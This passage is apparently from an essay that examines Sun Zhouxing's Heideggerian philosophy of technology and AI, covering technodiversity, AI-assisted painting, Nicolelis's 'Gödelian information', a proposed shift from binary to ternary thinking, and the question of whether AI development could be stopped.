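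### One world civilisation or several technologies?

According to Heidegger's formula, the technological world is Western in origin and global in extent. Sun applies this diagnosis to China with little adjustment, and Wang and Wang report that he considers reflection on modernity particularly urgent there. Hui partly supports him, citing the historian Arnold Toynbee's observation that East Asian countries turned Europeans away in the sixteenth century because they brought their religion with their technology, but accepted the technology in the nineteenth, when it came without the religion and seemed neutral. If Heidegger is right that technology is never neutral, these countries also imported a way of seeing the world.

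But in *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (2017), Hui describes globalisation as the process by which technology and economic power turned one region's view of the world into a supposedly global one. A view that spread this way has no special claim to be the only one. Hui therefore calls for "technodiversity", or several ways of developing technology, each growing out of a particular place and its ideas about nature. He thinks diversity of thought and of living species will not last without it.

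Michailowski gives an example of what this might look like in China. Driverless cars in Qufu, a city with a strong Confucian character, might follow a rule of courtesy and yield to others, while cars in Lhasa might drive slowly to avoid killing animals, even insects. But all these cars would use the same sensors, maps and data centres, and only their settings would differ. Hui criticises this kind of multiculturalism, which treats culture as separate from technology. His project would have to change farming, industry and universities themselves, and he admits that the thinking it requires does not yet exist in a finished form.

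Sun's account of a worldwide rule of technology still holds as a description of the present despite Hui's objection, and Hui himself expects the process to go on for a long time. The objection is stronger against the idea that a philosophy of the future must start from one technological condition that everyone shares. Sun could partly answer it from Chinese thought, because he believes that traditional Chinese philosophy and Heidegger both resist the Western preference for logic and formal argument. Heidegger also hoped for some help from old traditions in Russia or China, but he insisted that any real turn had to come from within the Western tradition, where the technological world began.

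### The individual, the family and twofold thinking

Sun's own proposals start with how people experience time and space. According to Wang and Wang, he believes that the experience of time as linear, along with faith in scientific progress, has dissolved since the mid-nineteenth century. He proposes "circular time" (圆性时间) instead, which draws on Nietzsche's eternal recurrence and Heidegger's early account of the future, and "concrete space" (实性空间), the space of particular places rather than of coordinates. These ideas fit the start of the argument, because physics needs uniform time and abstract space to calculate anything in advance. But his historical claim is doubtful, since faith in progress flourished in the later nineteenth century and AI companies still depend on it. Sun is more convincing if he means that linear time has lost its authority among philosophers.

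Sun looks to the individual for resistance to the rule of technology. He regards the philosophy of existence, with its emphasis on individual, worldly and creative life, as a precondition for any philosophy of the future. In his interview with 苏, he recalls being moved by a performance at the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, in which a thousand people caked in clay walked through the city like zombies. He took it as a protest against politics under the rule of technology and as a question about where the individual stands.

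Zhang Xianglong distinguishes the individual, the family and the collective, and considers the family the most basic. His example is the bond between parents and children, who stand at different points in time but need each other. He also finds a cyclical time in this bond, which people live through as they care for their parents and their children succeed them. Wang and Wang read this as an indirect criticism of Sun's individualism.

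The criticism has some force, because a platform can most easily count and steer a person who is alone with a phone. Sun could reply that he means a creative individual rather than a solitary consumer, and that families use the same platforms. Families can also demand obedience, which is poor preparation for resistance. Still, the performance in Hamburg needed a thousand people to agree on a plan, and Sun's emphasis on the individual does little to explain how such people find one another.

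Sun calls the method behind these views twofold thinking. It goes back to his doctoral dissertation on Heidegger, who often describes pairs that belong together although neither can be reduced to the other, such as being and beings, or revealing and concealing. In *The Reasons for an Active Life*, Sun calls it "non-identical thinking" and considers it indispensable today. Applied to technology, it rules out both worship and wholesale refusal, much as Heidegger advised people in 1955 to say both yes and no to technical devices. This advice is sensible for someone deciding whether to keep a phone in the bedroom, but it is less useful to a government that must eventually either permit or prohibit a particular AI system.

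## What Sun concludes about AI and the human being

Sun drew his most hopeful conclusion about AI in a 2019 paper on Marx. He argued that AI and biotechnology were accelerating a double "technicisation", in which technology remakes the human mind and body and makes both less natural. AI works mainly on the mind and biotechnology on the body. He thought this would soon produce a new form of human being and a new kind of civilisation, possibly close to the future society Marx imagined.

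Marx hoped that people would one day no longer have to sell their labour and could develop their abilities freely. Machines that do most of the work would remove one obstacle to this. But Marx also wanted common ownership of the machines, and neither language models nor gene editing brings that closer. If a few companies own the technology, the new human beings could have free time but no income. Sun returned to this difficulty in 2026.

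Wei and Ma (2026), in *技术现象学视域下赛博格生存的考察*, reject the claim that a posthuman era has already arrived. They describe how people have grown together with technology since 2003, when the virtual world Second Life opened, first through internet platforms, then smartphones, and now generative AI. But they argue that daily life has not fundamentally changed, because new devices still depend on the old ones. The Rabbit R1, a pocket AI assistant from 2024, did little that a phone's voice assistant could not. They also argue that AI has not become a subject in its own right, since it runs on instructions and serves human purposes. Their example is the AI "revival" of dead relatives, which sounds mechanical as soon as a conversation calls for a white lie.

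The journal received this paper in May 2025, and the part about instructions and white lies is now outdated. AI systems now carry out long tasks with little guidance, and tact no longer reliably distinguishes them from people. The point about daily life is less dated, because most people still use AI through a phone or a computer.

Wei and Ma do not contradict Sun directly, since he only predicted a new human form for the near future, but they do make it necessary to say what would count as new. Sun's best candidate is what he calls "digital existence", which people now lead alongside their bodily existence. He describes it in *人类被AI取代的未来，还远吗？*, an interview with the media outlet Yitiao that Sina reposted in July 2026 but that seems to date from 2024. There he calls the phone an important part of the body and estimates that it takes up a third of daily life. Wei and Ma also think the phone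 stays on people's minds when they are not using it, but they see this as an attachment to a device, formed by a human being of the familiar kind.

### Fudan in the summer, Yicai in November

In the summer of 2026 Sun gave a lecture called "Humanity and AI Technology" at a philosophy conference at Fudan University in Shanghai. 孙 and colleagues, in their notice of 2 July, report that he explained what AI cannot take over with an idea borrowed from Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist known for connecting brains to machines. Nicolelis distinguishes Shannon information, which can be carried by a string of bits, from "Gödelian" information, which cannot. Sun finds the second kind in continuous and biochemical processes and calls it information about lived experience. He counts art, philosophy and non-technical knowledge as examples, and he considers Nicolelis's idea the most favourable defence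 of natural human beings to come out of science and technology.

Shangguan News (2026), in *AI时代认知外包*, covers another part of the lecture, on the outsourcing of thinking. Sun said that AI has changed who reads and who writes. This greatly extends what people can do, but he fears that their brains will shrink. He wants people to go on questioning, imagining and anticipating for themselves, and he called art and philosophy their last refuge. His claim about shrinking brains is speculation, but it is reasonable to worry that people will get less practice at thinking. Wei and Ma explain how this could happen with imagination, since someone who can look up every side of a thing no longer has to picture the sides that are out of view.

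In an interview published in Yicai on 29 November, Sun said that AI is surpassing human beings in both body and intellect and that nothing can be done about it "unless we decide to stop it". He added that people can also see this as a liberation, since writing and painting are tiring. He does not believe the technology leaders who promise new jobs, because he thinks the replacement is comprehensive this time. That leaves the problems of how to organise leisure for everybody and who will support the unemployed. In his view, society will have to redistribute wealth, and philosophy and art will have to help people plan very long lives and find new pleasures in what he calls an age of "longevity and boredom".

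The 2019 paper's argument depended on these conditions. Sun says little about how to meet them, except that welfare states have prepared and that he believes China is preparing too.

Sun went further on creativity, calling generative AI a "living body" that can surprise people because it produces variation and chance results. He argued that if surprising change is art, then AI makes art. His main example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which professionals first took for a mistake. Sun said that nobody can explain this move if AI has no consciousness. AlphaGo's designers, however, can explain it without assuming consciousness. One neural network proposed moves, another estimated the chances of winning, and a search compared the continuations. This explanation does not prove that AlphaGo had no consciousness.

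Sun also suggested defining self-consciousness as feedback on one's own behaviour, a definition that would include a thermostat. He cited Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, as a sign that algorithms may create life. The game's patterns are surprising, but they involve no chance, since the same starting grid always leads to the same result. Sun admitted that he had not thought the matter through. He doubted whether people are entitled to judge something that may be tens of thousands of times more powerful than they are, a doubt that also applies to his own verdict that AI is alive.

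### Six hundred thousand pictures

Sun told 苏 about an exhibition of AI-assisted oil paintings that Pan Yunhe, a former president of Zhejiang University, supervised in the first half of 2026. Pan's corpus holds 600,000 pictures and grows every day. Sun asked the painter Sun Yao, who was also at the interview, whether he had seen 5,000 paintings or 10,000, and said that nobody could look through Pan's collection in a lifetime. Whether that is true depends on how long a person spends on each picture. At a minute per picture and ten hours a day, it would take under three years, but at an hour per picture it would take 68 years without sleep.

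Sun uses the number to show that machines are bound to overtake handwork. He does not call the corpus standing-reserve, so this reading is a reconstruction, based on the steps Heidegger lists for the power plant on the Rhine. Scanning unlocks the paintings from the walls where they hung. Training transforms them into numerical values, which the model stores until somebody types a request. Sun is impressed that the system can combine the fixed vanishing point of Western painting with the shifting viewpoints of Chinese painting. Heidegger would call this switching about, because two ways of seeing a landscape have become settings that a user can mix. If Pan deleted one of the 600,000 pictures, the output would hardly change, just as removing one lump of coal would hardly affect a power station.

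Living artists are also part of the stock. In the Yitiao interview, Sun says that their personal styles have become "big data", and he expects their lawsuits to fail because they will not find a "subject" to sue. He was too pessimistic about finding one, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. However, that case was about copies of books, not style.

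Painters treated older pictures as stock long before computers. The *Mustard Seed Garden Manual* of 1679 offered Chinese painters rocks, trees and figures to copy and recombine. But learners had to study each rock closely and practise painting it, whereas someone using the model need not have seen any of the pictures it was trained on. Heidegger's description therefore fits the corpus well, but it fits the exhibition less well, because visitors can look at a single canvas there as they would at any other. Sun even thinks AI art gives visitors more to do, since they can watch the work form and take part in it. He plans to show paintings by people and by AI together, without labels.

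### Inevitable, unless we stop it

Sun says that AI will inevitably surpass people unless they stop it. The remark is consistent in itself, because "inevitably" describes what will happen if nobody intervenes. But it conflicts with his earlier statement in the Yitiao interview that no force can resist technology any longer and that it has become humanity's settled fate, which implies that people cannot stop AI. He may have changed his mind since.

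It is hard to tell who "we" refers to in the November version. In the earlier interview, Sun described technology as something like an autonomous system and asked whether Elon Musk, Jensen Huang or Bill Gates was driving it. He answered yes and no. If nobody is driving technology, it is unclear who could stop it. A laboratory that halted alone would leave the field to its competitors, so a halt would have to bind all laboratories, and Sun names nobody who could enforce that. He comes closest when he says that every citizen has a duty to join the discussion about technology and its consequences. A halt is at least physically possible, because training the largest models takes specialised chips and huge data centres that governments can find and inspect.

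Heidegger's notion of destining would correct the talk of a settled fate, but it does not supply the missing "we". Sun's forecast extrapolates from recent progress, which is reasonable for the intellect, especially on the day of the Riemann proof. His examples, a collection of paintings and a game of Go, are much weaker evidence about bodies.

### Not digital, but perhaps not beyond machines

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) summarises how John Lucas and Roger Penrose used this result to argue that the human mind is more than a computer, because people can see that many such systems are consistent even though the systems cannot prove it. But people also misjudge consistency. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted his own system until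 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

Singularity Weblog's *The Singularity Isn’t Near and the Brain Can’t Be Simulated* describes Gödelian information as information that no computer can compute. According to Nicolelis Lab, Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argue from biology and evolution, as well as logic, that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, will ever simulate the brain. Nicolelis told Miles that the brain is an organism and not a mechanism.

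Even if he is right that the brain does something no digital computer can do, engineers could still try to build another kind of machine. Campero and colleagues point out that an argument from the brain's analog processes applies only to digital systems. It doesn't rule out neuromorphic AI, which uses hardware modelled on nerve cells. Mathematicians know of differential equations that an analog device could solve but a digital one could not. It is an open question whether the brain solves any of them, and whether consciousness would need it to. To get from "not digital" to "not reproducible by machines", Sun would have to add that only living tissue can do what the brain does. Nicolelis believes something like this, but it is a separate claim that needs its own defence.

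His own work shows how much digital machines can already read from a brain. Miles describes the brain-controlled exoskeleton that a paralysed man used to make the opening kick of the 2014 World Cup. A computer could read his intention to kick, but presumably not what it was like for him to kick a ball again.

Sun's concessions in November cause more trouble for the argument. He grants that AI, which runs on digital chips, can already imitate brushwork almost completely, is creative and is in some sense alive. If so, making art and being alive do not require Gödelian information. Sun can avoid the contradiction by separating the work from the experience of making it, as Sun Yao does when he describes his struggle with the canvas as an experience that belongs to him alone. No machine can have that experience for him, but neither can another painter, so the experience does not distinguish people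 from machines, and it will not protect a painter's income.

Sun still told Su (苏) that AI cannot replace human feeling, life experience and bodily memory. Yet at the opening of Sun Yao's exhibition, Sun Zhouxing asked whether there is anything digital technology cannot express, a question he had answered at Fudan a few months earlier. He said that if there is not, the profession is "over".

### From binary to ternary

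Sun also told the Fudan audience that humanity should move from a binary to a ternary order. In November he used a different Chinese word, 三进制 (base three), and announced an article on it that he expects to attract attention. The article does not seem to have appeared by early December. In Yicai he argues briefly that binary thinking is a matter of yes or no, that people often have to answer "I don't know", and that binary is not naturally the best system.

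He is right on the last point in a narrow sense. The number eleven is 1011 in binary and 102 in ternary, so ternary needs fewer digits, but each digit must have three possible states instead of two. One measure of a base's efficiency is the number of digits times the number of states per digit. For large numbers, this grows with *b*/ln *b*, where *b* is the base. That ratio is about 2.89 for base two and 2.73 for base three, which is about 5% lower. Engineers at Moscow State University built a ternary computer, Setun, in 1958. Binary became standard largely because circuits can distinguish two voltage levels more reliably than three.

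None of this changes what a computer can compute. Two bits have four possible states, enough to represent one ternary digit, so a binary machine can imitate a ternary one step by step. Campero and colleagues note that two machines can compute the same function by different methods, and consciousness might depend on the method. This could help Sun, but a new base need not bring a new method, since the same sorting procedure can run in either base. Ternary digits are also just as discrete as binary ones, so they come no closer to the continuous processes in which Sun locates Gödelian information.

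A binary computer can represent "I don't know", because that depends on the logic it uses and not on its number base. In the three-valued logic of the mathematician Stephen Kleene, a statement can be true, false or unknown. "Unknown and false" is false, while "unknown and true" is unknown. Databases have handled missing entries this way for decades on binary hardware. A language model goes further and gives every possible next word a probability. Even in a single circuit, whether a voltage means yes or no depends on how it is interpreted. Campero and colleagues describe a circuit that outputs five volts only when both its inputs are at five volts. It computes "and" if five volts means "true", and "or" if five volts means "false".

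The Fudan version, which concerns an order rather than a number base, is more promising. Suppose the software in a benefits office can only approve or refuse applications. Adding a third outcome, which passes doubtful cases to a human official, would matter to applicants, and the office could do it without replacing any chips.

### Letting be

When Yitiao asked how ordinary people should face new technology, Sun offered the advice he gives himself, which is to be open and put up with contradictions, and to relax, for which he used the English words "let be". The phrase recalls *Gelassenheit* (usually translated as "releasement"), Heidegger's word for saying both yes and no to technical devices, though Sun did not mention Heidegger. In Sun's more everyday version, he wonders whether to replace a phone that is two or three years old, and admits that he tells children not to play with their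 phones but cannot control the time he spends on his own.

Releasement is more than calm. A hospital that practised it would remain free to leave a diagnosis to its doctors even after software could make it, and would first ask whether the software makes a patient appear as a person with a history or as a score. This is a real form of restraint because it breaks the habit of using a technology just because it is available.

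For Thomson, restraint begins with thinking. He starts from 1951 lectures in which Heidegger told his students that the most thought-provoking thing is that we are still not thinking. Heidegger's word for "thought-provoking", *bedenklich*, ordinarily means "worrying", so the developments that alarm people also give them something to think about. Thomson writes that to notice this, they must step back, at least briefly, from the growing demand to stop or control these technologies before it is too late.

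Thomson would first step back from an action like Sun's decision to stop AI. This is reasonable, since people who halt a machine in a panic may not have asked what they want to protect. But AI research continues in the meantime, so it matters a great deal how long the step back lasts. Wei and Ma also recommend slowing down, and they think the nostalgic internet styles Frutiger Aero and vaporwave can help. The glossy bubbles and blue skies of old software remind people what they once hoped technology would be like, which helps them notice what has gone wrong since. But stopping AI would take a political decision, and Sun has not explained how people who have learned to let technology be would come to make it.
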